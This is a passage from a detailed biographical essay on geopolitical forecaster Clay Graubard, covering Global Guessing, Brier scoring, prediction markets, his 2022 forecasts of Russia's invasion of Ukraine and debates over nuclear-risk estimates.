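# Clay Graubard: his path into forecasting, Global Guessing, and his views on what can be predicted

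## Education, Global Guessing and later work

Clay Graubard is a geopolitical forecaster who estimates the probability of events such as wars, elections and treaties. In November 2020 he and Andrew Eaddy launched Global Guessing, a website of forecasts and interviews. Other forecasters know him mainly for his forecast on Ukraine. While still a master's student at Oxford, he put the chance of a Russian invasion above 90% by 12 February 2022, twelve days before it began. The fullest account of how he became a forecaster is his own, in an interview recorded on 27 April 2022 for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He was interviewed alongside Robert de Neufville, who had been forecasting for much longer.

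### The practice he took up

A probability forecast gives the percentage chance that a clearly defined event will happen by a set date. "There is a 70% chance that the two governments sign a ceasefire by 1 June" can be scored, while "Tensions may rise" is too vague to score. The usual measure is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the ceasefire is signed by the deadline and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is not. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

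Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule, where lower is better. Someone who believes 70% but announces 90% to sound bolder has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%. Announcing 70% would give an expected score of 0.21. It takes many questions to tell skill from luck, though, because even a well-judged 70% forecast should miss three times in ten.

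Forecasters often begin from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened in the past. Sometimes they need almost nothing else. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Graubard gave the example of a question on whether the United States would default on its debt. The base rate is so low that he felt able to answer without picturing detailed scenarios.

Forecasting owes most of its standing to a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, which set out around 2011 to learn whether anyone could forecast world events substantially better than chance. Several teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, dominated. De Neufville, who took part as what he called a "lab rat", said the team's approach was simply to find the people who kept doing well. Some of them consistently beat subject-matter experts, and even intelligence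 analysts with access to classified information. Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of the project, calls such people superforecasters. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, understood that the title went to the top 2% of a forecasting pool. De Neufville thought that was right but did not know exactly how the company sets the threshold. He added that plenty of good forecasters elsewhere have never received the title.

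fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of the research, found strong evidence that certain tools improve foresight and agreed that new methods had outperformed highly trained analysts. But it also called much of the literature immature.

Most forecasters now work on forecasting platforms, websites that collect and combine many people's probabilities. Metaculus, one of the largest, keeps score for thousands of participants, according to its *FAQ*. In 2022, Graubard advised newcomers to use Good Judgment Open or Hypermind for geopolitics, INFER (which the US government largely funds) for defence, and Metaculus for a wide range of topics. For culture, crypto and short-term questions, he suggested prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

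### From a reading list to a website

Graubard came to forecasting through a course taught by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Dafoe told students to read the introduction to *Superforecasting*, the book that Tetlock wrote with Dan Gardner about the tournament and its winners, and Graubard read the whole thing. He was interested in scientific method and theory in the social sciences, and he told 80,000 Hours that he saw forecasting as a "really great technology and method that wasn't being used". This was during lockdown. He passed the book to Eaddy, and the two started making their own forecasts, just to get better at it.

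Global Guessing opened in mid-November 2020 with a forecast of that year's presidential election in Burkina Faso, which few English-language outlets would have forecast. Fifty-one weeks later, it reported having produced 34 forecasts, 43 podcast episodes and a newsletter, a high output for two people with other commitments.

Graubard then made what he called a passion project part of his degree. By April 2022 he was in the last year of his master's in international relations, writing a thesis on geopolitical forecasting and the use of international relations theory. The student handbook did not clearly allow such research, so he had to persuade his adviser to accept the topic, which he described as a "semi-long campaign". He was then spending about two hours a day on forecasts, and more time on the academic literature about forecasting. His Effective Altruism Forum profile includes a fitting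 quotation from Kant, who argued that when a theory is of little practical use, the problem is too little theory. Tetlock's tournament had become known for identifying good forecasters, whatever their background, and Graubard wanted to know what international relations theory could add.

### What the founders published

The two founders ran their projects through Baserate.io, which published Global Guessing and Crowd Money, a newsletter and podcast about prediction markets. Global Guessing carried the founders' forecasts, conversations with forecasters, and collections of crowd predictions. In 2022 its main subjects were the war in Ukraine and the negotiations over the JCPOA, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

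One regular series, Metaculus Mondays, covered questions from that platform. When fighting broke out between Israel and the Palestinians in May 2021, Metaculus had no suitable question that week, so the founders wrote their own. Global Guessing explained that a single question about a ceasefire or a death toll would have captured only one aspect of the conflict, so they wrote six that together gave a view of where it stood and where it might end. They also had to write the resolution criteria, the rules that set in advance what counts as a yes. A forecast is of little use without these rules, because people who disagree about what "ceasefire" means can all claim to have been right.

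The collections of crowd forecasts probably reached more people than the founders' own forecasts did. Graubard compiled probabilities on Ukraine from Metaculus, Good Judgment and Hypermind, along with signals he found on Twitter. Shortly before the invasion, the blogger Scott Alexander used this compilation in *Mantic Monday*, his column on forecasting, with the line "Thanks to Clay Graubard for doing my work for me". Its forecasts ranged from about 48% to 60%, and Alexander attributed the differences to wording, since each site defined an invasion differently. Platforms that appear to disagree in such a collection may be answering slightly different questions, which readers can tell only by checking each site's definitions.

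### The podcasts

Global Guessing had two podcasts. The Global Guessing Weekly Podcast interviewed people in geopolitics and forecasting about their work. The Right Side of Maybe brought in an accomplished forecaster to go through three or four of their past predictions. Being on the right side of maybe means having given more than a 50% probability to what happened. Graubard wanted to discuss failures as much as successes, and he was especially interested in cases where a guest had privately disagreed with the crowd but not dared to say so. He told 80,000 Hours that it is hard to break away when the Metaculus forecast is 10% and you think 80%, because the crowd is usually right.

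The first guest on The Right Side of Maybe was Peter Wildeford, co-head of the think tank Rethink Priorities and one of the hundred top-ranked forecasters on Metaculus. He discussed his forecast of when the Suez Canal would clear after the container ship Ever Given blocked it in 2021. The blockage cost the world economy $10 billion a day, according to the show. Wildeford's estimate was more accurate than most, and he used it to make a triple-digit percentage return on Polymarket, a prediction market. Global Guessing's own forecast was less accurate than his, and the episode notes acknowledged that it had shown how hard the question was.

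Juan Cambeiro, a biostatistics student who had come first in Good Judgment Open's 2020 coronavirus challenge, went through three of his forecasts in one episode: US mortgage rates, US COVID deaths and the Tokyo Olympics. In two of them, he had rated the actual outcome more likely than not. The hosts spent part of the episode trying to work out where he went wrong on the third.

Some episodes of the weekly show were more technical. In July 2021 the guests were Ville Satopää and Marat Salikhov, who had written a paper with Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers on what makes some forecasts more accurate than others. Their model, as Global Guessing summarised it, splits a forecast into information, bias and noise. Information is whatever justifiably moves a forecaster away from the base rate. Bias is systematic error across many forecasts, such as rating every war ten percentage points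 too likely. Noise is material that a forecaster wrongly treats as informative. For example, a forecaster might raise the odds of war after a minister's bad-tempered speech, although ministers give such speeches all the time. Averaging many people's forecasts cancels a good deal of noise, but it does not remove any bias they share, and only research adds information.

Global Guessing did not draw a mass audience. Its Podbean feed, one of several places that carried the shows, lists about 4,500 downloads over 30 episodes. The site's guests are a better measure of its standing. They included Gaia Dempsey, the chief executive of Metaculus, and the forecaster then ranked first there, who goes by Datscilly.

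### The case for prediction markets

Graubard and Eaddy (2022) wrote *Forecasting, Prediction Markets and the Age of Better Information* for the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk in June 2022, ahead of a talk at Consensus, a large blockchain conference in Austin, Texas. They conceded that political and economic systems are too complex and interdependent for total foresight, but argued that these systems still have patterns that allow "reliable, partial foresight". For example, a child who hears a parent call out the child's full name can't be certain that trouble is coming, but it is a strong signal. They then argued that quantified forecasts are valuable and underused, and that prediction markets look like a vital tool for getting people to use them.

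Suppose a prediction market contract pays $1 if an event happens and sells for 60 cents. A trader who believes the true chance is 80% expects to make 20 cents on each contract, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. Anyone who thinks the price is too high has the same reason to sell. The price therefore roughly summarizes what people with money at stake believe, and outsiders can use it as a free probability estimate. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* traces the idea from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices pool scattered knowledge better than a central planner can to a 2007 statement in which Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars said such markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making".

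Two claims about prediction markets are involved here, and either could be true without the other. The first, about accuracy, appeared in the caption to the picture above CoinDesk's article, which said that "prediction markets generate more accurate forecasts than other methods". The founders relied on the second, about adoption, which is that markets will bring probabilities to people who would never visit Metaculus.

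The best evidence then available on accuracy did not favor prediction markets. Just before the invasion of Ukraine, the forecasts in Graubard's collection put its chance at between 48% and 60%. Alexander found the play-money market Manifold at 36% and a new site, Insight Prediction, at 22%, even though the latter claimed to have $93,000 invested. The three best-known real-money sites, PredictIt, Polymarket and Kalshi, had no market on the question. One question proves little, but this was the most important one of the year, and the markets that covered it were further off than the volunteers.

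Much of the trouble came from markets with little money in them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022), Alexander compared prices on the next US presidential nominees. He thought PredictIt's prices looked sensible, and its market had $13 million in it. Polymarket's had $30,000 and priced several implausible candidates at around 10% each. Correcting a bad price takes traders willing to lock up money until the event resolves, and in 2022 such traders were scarce outside a few popular topics.

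By 2025 a Polymarket price could make international news. On 10 October 2025, the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado. Tahmid reports in *In Defence Of Event Based Prediction Markets* that her odds had risen overnight from 3.75% to nearly 73%, some hours before the announcement. As forecasts, those prices would have earned Brier scores of about 0.93 and 0.07. The jump looked like an insider leak and prompted the committee to investigate, though its chairman doubted that the prize had ever leaked.

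If it was a leak, the episode supports Hayek's view more than Graubard and Eaddy's. Private knowledge did reach the public price, but without any study of patterns, which was Graubard and Eaddy's reason for believing in foresight. The price gave everyone else a few hours' notice of something they were about to hear anyway. It was badly wrong the evening before, when a good forecast would have been useful.

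The adoption claim has held up better, but only partly. Gamblers and journalists now watch prediction market prices. But a 2026 Asterisk article opens with "We all know they're casinos" and looks for evidence of any other use, which suggests the markets are still some way from being the vital tool the founders had in mind. Graubard cared about whether a probability would lead a ministry or a firm to change a decision. He told 80,000 Hours how much a business, an activist or an ordinary Ukrainian could have done with advance knowledge of the invasion.

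The founders' interviews had already pointed to a reason why the second kind of adoption is slow. In an episode recorded in August 2021, they asked Manas Chawla, who ran a student political-risk group called London Politica, whether clients who buy risk reports want accurate forecasts. Global Guessing introduced the episode by noting that many people prefer vague language to numbers for which someone can be held to account. If that is right, the problem is a lack of demand, and a market that makes probabilities easy to get doesn't help a manager who would rather not have them. The most promising exception is a company that runs a market among its own staff, because the people who will act on the forecasts have asked for them. Eaddy discussed Google's use of prediction markets in Oaklins' *Prediction markets*, an interview he gave soon after the Austin conference.

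### After the Austin talk

In the talk, the two founders presented markets as a remedy for distrust. CoinDesk's *Wanna Bet?* (11 June 2022) reports that they argued for empowering individuals through technology as trust in institutions declines. Alongside Baserate.io, Eaddy was by then an associate at Oaklins DeSilva+Phillips in New York.

In April Graubard said that the weekly podcast, which had become intermittent because of other commitments, would return to its old schedule and that The Right Side of Maybe would be back shortly. The newest episode on the Global Guessing feed is still the 31 March 2022 interview with the journalist Maxim Lott about Russia. It is unclear whether the website has published anything since 2022. No first-hand source cited here shows what Graubard does now, and the latest dated mention of his work is a line about the Austin talk in Astral Codex Ten on 14 June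 2022.

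## How he forecasts, and the invasion of Ukraine

Graubard makes few forecasts and spends a long time on each. Global Guessing published about two every three weeks in its first year, and some of the write-ups ran to thousands of words. Many strong forecasters make more forecasts and spend less time on each. Good Judgment asks its forecasters hundreds of questions a year, and Graubard told 80,000 Hours that some people get through 15 questions in half an hour. In the quick method he described, a forecaster might see that the crowd is at 60% and the base rate is 30%, read a little, decide the crowd is somewhat high, and enter a number at the low end of what others think.

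Quick forecasters build up a long track record, so it doesn't take many years to tell whether they are any good. De Neufville thought modest effort can sometimes get a forecaster 80% of the way. But he also thought that volunteers with full-time jobs and children update too slowly, and that his own scores would improve if he had more time for each question. Graubard's approach makes most sense for a question as important as a war, where the last 20% may be worth many hours. But it leaves few scored forecasts to judge him by.

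### How he builds a forecast

Graubard starts from a base rate. This is harder for wars than for a US debt default, because the forecaster has to choose which past cases to count. His example was the two decades or so in which the United States was the only superpower. He believes invasions are more common when there are several great powers, so a rate taken from those years would be too low for 2022. He uses international relations theory to decide which way to adjust the rate, but he has to guess by how much.

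Next he models the conflict by working out what each party wants, what limits it, and what it would give up to get its way. From this model, he lists signals, which are events that would raise or lower his probability estimate. A crisis produces far more news than anyone can weigh, so he uses the list to decide which news matters.

He looks for sources that disagree with one another. In February 2022 he was reading Russian state media, the Moscow Times, the Kyiv Independent and analysts of satellite and social media footage, mostly through Twitter lists so long that he had to split them into three. He tracked how reliable each account was and dropped those that kept getting things wrong. He also considered what a source stood to gain. He thought US intelligence deserved more trust on Ukraine than on the withdrawal from Afghanistan, because publicly predicting the Afghan government's collapse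 would have hurt American interests.

He has other people check his work, and thinks his best forecasts are the ones he made with others. He also runs a pre-mortem, in which he imagines that the forecast was badly wrong and tries to come up with a believable story of how that happened. If he can do this easily, he should revise the forecast.

When a forecast is close to 0% or 100%, he also counts possible worlds, which he doesn't do at 60%. He imagines 1,000 ways the next few months could go. At 96%, the event doesn't happen in 40 of them, and at 99%, it doesn't happen in ten. To raise a forecast from 96% to 99%, he has to work out what the 30 worlds he is ruling out look like and why each can no longer happen.

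### Ukraine, from 62% to 99%

In late January 2022, governments disagreed about whether there would be a war. Russia Matters' *Parsing the Evidence*, a survey of expert arguments, described the White House's answer as a qualified yes and the Kremlin's as a qualified no. Germany and France seemed to think Putin was bluffing, Britain seemed fairly sure he wasn't, and Kyiv was playing down the danger.

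Graubard's starting point included a scare from the year before. On 30 March 2021, *Rumours of War*, from the Estonian think tank ICDS, warned that Russia was moving towards another attack, but the full-scale invasion did not come that year. Graubard followed the military analyst Michael Kofman, who in April 2021 thought an invasion of the Donbas possible but unlikely. By December, Kofman was calling the new build-up different and saying he was very concerned. (The interview transcript misdates both of Kofman's assessments to 2011.) In September 2021, before the winter build-up, RAND researchers published a study of 25 Russian interventions since 1991. Russia Matters judged that the study's findings, combined with evidence from the following January, made an invasion more likely than not.

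Many people who doubted that Russia would invade reasoned that an invasion would be a blunder. De Neufville reasoned this way in January and later called it mirror imaging, the mistake of assuming that others see a situation as you do. Graubard had told friends and other forecasters before the war that, given what Putin knew, invading would not be irrational.

His model centred on Minsk II, the February 2015 agreement that ended the last period of heavy fighting in eastern Ukraine before the invasion. Graubard thought it would have given the two Russian-backed breakaway republics political autonomy inside Ukraine, and with it an effective veto over the country joining NATO or the EU. Some Western legal scholars dispute that it would have given them a veto. If he was right, carrying out Minsk II would have given Russia much of what it wanted without a war. But the agreement was so unpopular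 in Ukraine that Graubard expected President Zelenskyy to lose office if he carried it out. Graubard learned how much Minsk II mattered from a journalist who thought an invasion very unlikely, and he kept following the journalist partly to see when his view would change. The journalist first refused to discuss an invasion, then accepted that there was a small chance of one.

This explains why Graubard's forecast fell in January. It was about 62% around New Year and rose sharply as Russia escalated. Then the United States and Russia held substantive talks on European security, while France and Germany tried to revive four-way negotiations with Moscow and Kyiv over Minsk II. By February he thought both efforts had failed, and his forecast was 88%. He had also been watching for a credible American commitment to get involved, which would have given Russia more to lose by invading. He saw none,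 and high gas prices gave Putin leverage over Europe.

That left the possibility of a bluff. Wiblin thought at the time that nobody could know until troops crossed the border, because a bluff has to look exactly like a real threat. But a convincing bluff gets more expensive the longer it lasts, and in January an analyst in the Russia Matters survey was already arguing that the cost of keeping forces ready would make Moscow decide within a few months. In the final days, Russian units left their staging grounds for forward positions in small tactical groups. Graubard thought they could stay there for only about a week before Putin had to attack or visibly back down. He put the probability of an invasion at 98% five or six days before it began, and at 99% or more by 20 or 21 February.

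Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) lists most of the crowd figures below. The scores are Brier scores.

| Date in 2022 | Graubard, as he recalled it | Score | Metaculus community | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 January | 62% | 0.144 | no figure listed | |
| 18 January | falling, no figure given | | 52% | 0.230 |
| Start of February | 88% | 0.014 | 49% | 0.260 |
| 12 February | 90% or more | 0.010 or less | 65% | 0.123 |
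| 19–21 February | 99% or more | 0.0001 or less | 75% | 0.063 |
| 22 February | no figure given | | 89% | 0.012 |

His lead over the crowd was largest at the start of February, when the crowd's forecast was near 50% and there were still three weeks to act on a warning. Other skilled forecasters were closer to the crowd. Devlen (2022), a superforecaster who published dated forecasts in a newsletter, put the chance of a ground invasion at 50% on 6 February and 75% on 12 February.

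Besides the median of its users' forecasts, Metaculus also calculated a weighted prediction that gave more influence to people with better records. In mid-February, when Graubard was already above 90%, the median reached 79% and the weighted prediction was 65%, for scores of 0.044 and 0.123. The weighting made the forecast worse on this question, which suggests that the users with the best records were more cautious.

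Graubard gave his own figures from memory, two months after the invasion. At the time, he mostly shared other people's odds, as in the chart that Alexander reprinted. *Interlude*, a Global Guessing newsletter issued in February 2022, asked subscribers for their probabilities without giving the founders' own. De Neufville, who had discussed his own doubts with Graubard, accepted the account and said that Graubard had been much more right than he was. This is decent evidence that Graubard expected war early, but it can't confirm that his forecast was 62% or 88% on a particular day.

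The comparison is also loose because he didn't give the deadline or exact definition behind his percentages, while Metaculus's question covered an invasion at any time in 2022. One question on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site required at least 50,000 Russian troops to enter Ukraine, and the crowd's final forecast there was 89%. The real invasion was large enough to count under any sensible definition, so the differences in wording affect the final scores less than they affected the forecasts.

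### Were the last few points worth it?

By the end, Graubard was spending eight or nine hours a day on the question, and he wondered aloud whether going from 96% to 99% had been worth 40 hours. Judged by his Brier score, it wasn't, because the score improved by only 0.0015, from 0.0016 to 0.0001. His forecast on 12 February scored at least 0.11 better than the Metaculus community's, a difference more than seventy times as large.

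The difference between 96% and 99% would still matter for some decisions. It cuts the chance of peace from one in 25 to one in 100, and a company insuring property in Kharkiv should care about a fourfold difference, but only if the 99% is right. De Neufville doubted that anyone could know that.

He objected that forecasts of 96% to 99% leave too little room for things the forecaster hasn't thought of. He said unknown possibilities can almost account for a 2% chance by themselves. He had made the same mistake several times with COVID, when he felt sure what would happen next and then a new variant arrived.

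Graubard replied that he had gone to 98% only in the last days, when few ways out remained. Zelenskyy could have carried out Minsk II on his own, or Kyiv and Moscow could have been negotiating in secret. De Neufville asked whether conceding on Minsk would have stopped the war. Graubard wasn't certain, but he thought it would have made an invasion on 24 February very unlikely.

The reply justifies a high number but doesn't fully answer the objection. Graubard assigned his remaining 2% to a secret deal, a possibility he could name, which left almost nothing for the ones he couldn't. He accepted the general point and advised forecasters to be wary whenever they feel very confident. A forecast of about 95% would have left room for surprises and barely hurt his score, since it scores 0.0025.

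The invasion can't show which of them was right about the last few percentage points. Suppose one forecaster's 99% predictions come true 99 times in 100 and another's come true 90 times in 100. A single success is 1.1 times as likely from the first as from the second, so a reader who didn't know which of the two had made a correct prediction should raise the probability that it was the first from 50% to about 52%. It would take dozens of such forecasts to tell them apart.

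Graubard's forecast is better evidence that he understood this conflict. At the start of February he gave an invasion an 88% chance, 1.8 times the Metaculus crowd's 49%. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely to be right should, after the invasion, have put about 64% on his. That is a little generous to him, because more than 900 people had forecast the question on Metaculus alone. In a group that size, some people will be far above the average by luck, and those are the people everyone hears about afterwards.

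### His other forecasts

Graubard was also proud that in 2021 he and Eaddy correctly predicted that the United States would not rejoin the Iran nuclear deal. At one point their forecast was 20%. For their pre-mortem, they asked whether they could make a convincing case for 80%, then used what they found to adjust the forecast. Good Judgment Open's question about the deal, *Before 1 January 2022, will the U.S. officially rejoin the JCPOA?* (2021), closed with the answer "No". A 20% forecast on that question would have scored 0.04.

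The founders also correctly forecast Ghana's presidential election of December 2020. Graubard said the polls had not pointed to an especially close race, so the correct forecast is weaker evidence of his skill. He valued the forecast mostly for what he learned, because the result was contested and he followed Ghanaian politics closely for two or three weeks afterwards.

The founders badly misjudged how fast the alpha variant of COVID would spread in the United States. Alpha had grown quickly in Britain and France, and they didn't allow for a rival variant already in the United States that might outcompete it and slow its spread. De Neufville's objection applies here too, because they had missed a whole part of the problem, and more careful work on the other parts would not have helped.

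Graubard's largest mistake on Ukraine was underestimating Western help. He hadn't expected the scale of the sanctions, the weapons or, above all, the intelligence that the United States gave Ukraine. The mistake came from the same model he had used successfully in February. He had seen no sign that Washington would commit itself, which was part of why he thought an invasion made sense for Putin. The Kremlin could reasonably have expected little American help too.

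Most people misjudged the course of the war. Forecasters had given Kyiv a 69% chance of falling by April, and two weeks later they had lowered that to 14%, according to *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022). In late April Graubard still thought people might be exaggerating Russia's failure. He pointed out that Ukraine was larger than Iraq and better defended, and that Western audiences were seeing the war mainly from the Ukrainian side. He suggested looking again in three months to see, for example, whether Russia had taken Odesa, and by then it had not.

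In April 2022 Graubard put the chance that China would invade Taiwan within five years at two or three times the Metaculus figure, without giving a number. He suspected that China had been waiting for a good opportunity, and that a Russian defeat in Ukraine might persuade it that the opportunity was closing. De Neufville disagreed, because he thought that China had now seen how much an invader can lose and was doing well enough by applying pressure slowly. As of early December 2026 China has not invaded, and the five years end in less than five months. If China still hasn't invaded by then, the crowd will have the better score, but probably not by much. Had Metaculus been at 10%, for instance, it would score 0.01 and Graubard between 0.04 and 0.09.

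### Experts and generalists

Tetlock's early research gave a bad name to "hedgehogs", the forecasters' term for experts who see the world through one big theory. Graubard thinks the case against them has been oversold. He agreed that a forecast resting on theory alone, or on a rigid worldview, will do poorly. But he credited his training in international relations with helping him on Ukraine, and he thought theory most useful to someone with many hours to spend on one question. He also argued that half an hour on the phone with a paper's author can teach a forecaster more than reading the paper, and that experts can learn to forecast as well as superforecasters.

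De Neufville agreed with much of this. He knew political scientists who were excellent at forecasting politics, and he wanted more contact with specialists. But he still expected people with a single framework to do worse, and he was often not very interested in experts' probabilities. Knowing a subject and judging probabilities seemed to him to be different skills. He wanted experts to answer factual questions, read his reasoning, and point out anything he had missed that everyone in their field knew.

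The war partly supported his view. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion* discusses a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that criticized professional analysts for misjudging Ukraine's ability to hold out. De Neufville had mostly believed the same expert consensus that Russia would perform better, because he didn't know enough about its army to argue. Asking the experts only for facts might not have prevented his mistake, since they were wrong about the army's strength.

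## Nuclear war, existential risk and the limits of forecasting

In late April 2022, two months into the war, Graubard put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon at 12.5%. He told 80,000 Hours that a good argument could lower his estimate to 8%, and that he could also see himself raising it. He expected any first use to be inside Ukraine and to involve a tactical weapon, which is designed for the battlefield.

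### A forecast without a deadline

Graubard asked whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon before it signed a peace deal with Ukraine or Kyiv fell, whereas forecasting platforms usually asked whether one would go off by a set date. He thought forecasting a date would require inside information about how governments were making decisions and how quickly one step would lead to the next. He found it more useful to work out what the steps might be.

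In one path he described, Russia starts with an atmospheric nuclear test that harms nobody and posts dramatic footage of it to frighten Western markets. The West reacts badly. Russia then attacks a Western aid shipment or sets off a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine as a show of force. NATO responds with a no-fly zone, which its pilots would have to enforce by shooting at Russian aircraft, and the war spreads.

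He also worried about commitments that looked harmless at the time. If NATO countries gave Ukraine all their Soviet-designed MiG fighters and those ran out, they would have to either abandon Ukraine or find it American jets, and perhaps train its pilots in Poland. He wanted the West to announce how it would respond to particular Russian actions and then do no more than that. De Neufville objected that drawing a line would also show Russia what it could do without crossing it, and that no Western leader could announce that chemical weapons were acceptable.

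Graubard's 12.5% can't be compared directly with one-year forecasts because his question has no end date. If the risk stayed constant throughout the war, 12.5% would mean about 6.5% a year for a two-year war and 2.6% a year for a five-year war. He said only that the war could easily last a year or longer.

In a newsletter post on 2 March, *Could Russia use nuclear weapons?* (2022), de Neufville had put a 4% chance on at least one death from nuclear use by 1 July, not counting tests. He had no good base rate. He thought the risk of nuclear escalation was about 0.4% a year in normal times, and he scaled that up because of the war. A forecaster he admired said 20%, which seemed much too high to him, while 1% seemed too low. He settled on 4% because it "felt right". By late April he thought 4% had been too high and his estimate was nearer 1%, partly because he had learned that ordering a nuclear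 strike takes more steps than he had assumed. Graubard thought 1% was too low. He expected more massacres like the one at Bucha, each bringing more Western involvement.

Metaculus recruited 13 of its most experienced forecasters to answer nuclear questions about the rest of 2022. On 24 March, their median forecast was a 2% chance that a Russian nuclear weapon would kill someone outside Russia, and a chance of 1% or less of any nuclear detonation in Ukraine. They gave an 11% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon at all, mostly because they thought it might carry out a test. Graubard's first step, the atmospheric test, would have counted towards the 11% but not the 2%.

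A 2% chance over the nine months left in the year is about 2.6% a year. Graubard and the Metaculus forecasters may have agreed almost exactly about the yearly risk if he was thinking of a five-year war, but his estimate was nearly five times theirs if he meant a one-year war.

### The chance of a strike on London

In the same interview, Graubard recalled a forecast he had made in March for Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. He thought he had put the chance of a nuclear strike on London at 1.3%, compared with the group's 0.8%. Wiblin, who lives in London, said this seemed really high.

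He was right to be surprised, because both numbers were yearly estimates of nuclear war between Russia and NATO, not of a strike on London, as Samotsvety's *Nuclear Risk Forecasts* (March 2022) shows. The group thought such a war had an 18% chance of reaching London, which put its estimate for a strike on the city at 0.14% a year. Applying the same 18% to Graubard's estimate gives 0.23%, less than a fifth of what he remembered.

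Samotsvety had asked him to check its work because he was following Ukraine more closely than its members were. He gave a 3% chance of nuclear escalation in Ukraine, with a range from 1% to 8%. He put the chance of it then spreading to NATO at 55%, but was much less sure of this, with a range from 10% to 90%. Samotsvety turned these into the 1.3%, although 3% of 55% is 1.65%, and its report doesn't explain the difference. That discrepancy matters less than the width of his ranges. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.1% and multiplying the high ends gives 7.2%, about a seventyfold difference in risk after only two steps.

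The group's main question was whether people should leave London. Eight forecasters estimated the chance that a resident would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. They multiplied the probabilities of four steps and got 24 in a million. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear weapons specialist at the think tank New America, used the same steps and got 370 in a million.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
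| Russia and NATO fight a nuclear war within the month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| It reaches London | 18% | 65% |
| A well-informed resident fails to get out first | 25% | 70% |
| A resident who stayed dies | 78% | 78% |
| Overall chance of death | 24 in a million | 370 in a million |

Scoblic objected to starting with nuclear war, which has no precedent between nuclear powers. Conventional fighting between Russia and NATO would almost certainly come first, and the two sides have a long history of coming close to such fighting and avoiding it. He put conventional war at 5% a year and its chance of turning nuclear at 25%. The result, 1.25% a year, was not far from the group's 0.8%.

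Scoblic's main complaint was about the 18%, which implies an 82% chance that a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would stop before it reached London. Strategists have argued since the early Cold War about whether anyone could control such a war, and Scoblic thought the group had taken a confident position on an open question. He quoted General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said of the command's annual exercise, "It ends the same way every time," meaning in global nuclear war. Scoblic also thought that expressing the danger as hours of life lost trivialized it.

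Part of the gap came from a misunderstanding. Samotsvety had in mind readers who would leave London at the first serious warning, while Scoblic had pictured people trying to get out after a nuclear war had begun. In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), Alexander called this a "fake disagreement" and estimated that the two sides' figures would still differ by a factor of about eight without it.

The disagreement over the 18% was harder to resolve. The group replied that not knowing the answer doesn't make it 50%. It listed four ways a nuclear crisis could go: a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, or further escalation. Someone with no idea which would happen, it argued, should give each 25%. Scoblic answered that one could just as well split containment into several outcomes, such as one battlefield, one region or the whole of Ukraine, and get a much lower chance of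 escalation. No data could settle this, because no such war has ever happened.

Forecasters could still rule out some estimates. In the discussion below the report, a reader suggested that the risk that month might be 100 times the average. The Samotsvety forecaster Misha Yagudin pointed out that a long-run average already includes the crises. If a crisis this serious had a 10% chance of happening, the risk during it could be at most ten times the average, even if there were no risk the rest of the time. The reader accepted the argument and lowered his estimate.

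Forecasters grew more worried that autumn, as Ukraine retook territory and Putin called up more troops. Samotsvety's October 2022 update gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year, with its seven forecasters' estimates ranging from 0.5% to 42%. Their worry eased within weeks. *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon* put the chance of a hostile nuclear detonation in Europe before 30 April 2023 at 4%, less than half its forecasters' estimate three weeks earlier.

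As of early December 2026, Russia has not used a nuclear weapon. De Neufville's 4% forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.0016, and the Metaculus forecasters' 2% has a score of 0.0004. Graubard's 12.5% will score 0.016, the worst of the three, if the war ends without nuclear use. These scores are weak evidence of who was right. Even if all three had answered the same question, the absence of nuclear use would have been only 1.1 times as likely under a 2% forecast as under a 12.5% one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *Ukraine Post #8*, writing that scoring rules were essentially useless for this kind of question. He argued that people could look back at whether their reasoning had been good, but that saying "I was right" would be meaningless.

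### His argument about existential risk

In April, Graubard refused to spend time on a question about a nuclear first strike outside Ukraine. He thought such a strike was too many steps away and that forecasting it depended on too much information nobody had yet. Two months later, he turned this reasoning into a general argument.

A workshop on long-term forecasting took place at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute on 29 and 30 June 2022. One subject was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuño Sempere, who worked on the London forecast, published notes on the workshop that mentioned one of Graubard's points. Graubard then opened an account on the Effective Altruism Forum to state it in full.

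Graubard began from an answer Tetlock used to give sceptics, that forecasting works in a "Goldilocks zone" of questions no more than a few years out, with good information and plenty of past data. Graubard thought the zone needed a better definition. In his version, forecasters need good data and good theory, and the system effects must be manageable.

The term comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose 1997 book *System Effects* is about what happens when everything in a system is connected. Suppose a country buys missiles to deter its neighbour. The neighbour looks for an ally, the ally's rivals become nervous, and the country that bought the missiles may end up less safe. The consequences of its action were indirect, delayed and dependent on how everyone else responded. System effects were also why Graubard, in April, was not certain that carrying out Minsk II would have prevented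 the invasion.

Tetlock had replied to Jervis in a 2012 article written with Michael Horowitz and Richard Herrmann. They took the difficulty seriously but wanted to use tournaments to test how far forecasters could get. Graubard saw an "implicit bargain" in the article, apparently that forecasters would keep to questions where system effects were manageable. He asked Tetlock whether forecasting existential risk broke the bargain, and what Jervis, who had died the previous December, would have said.

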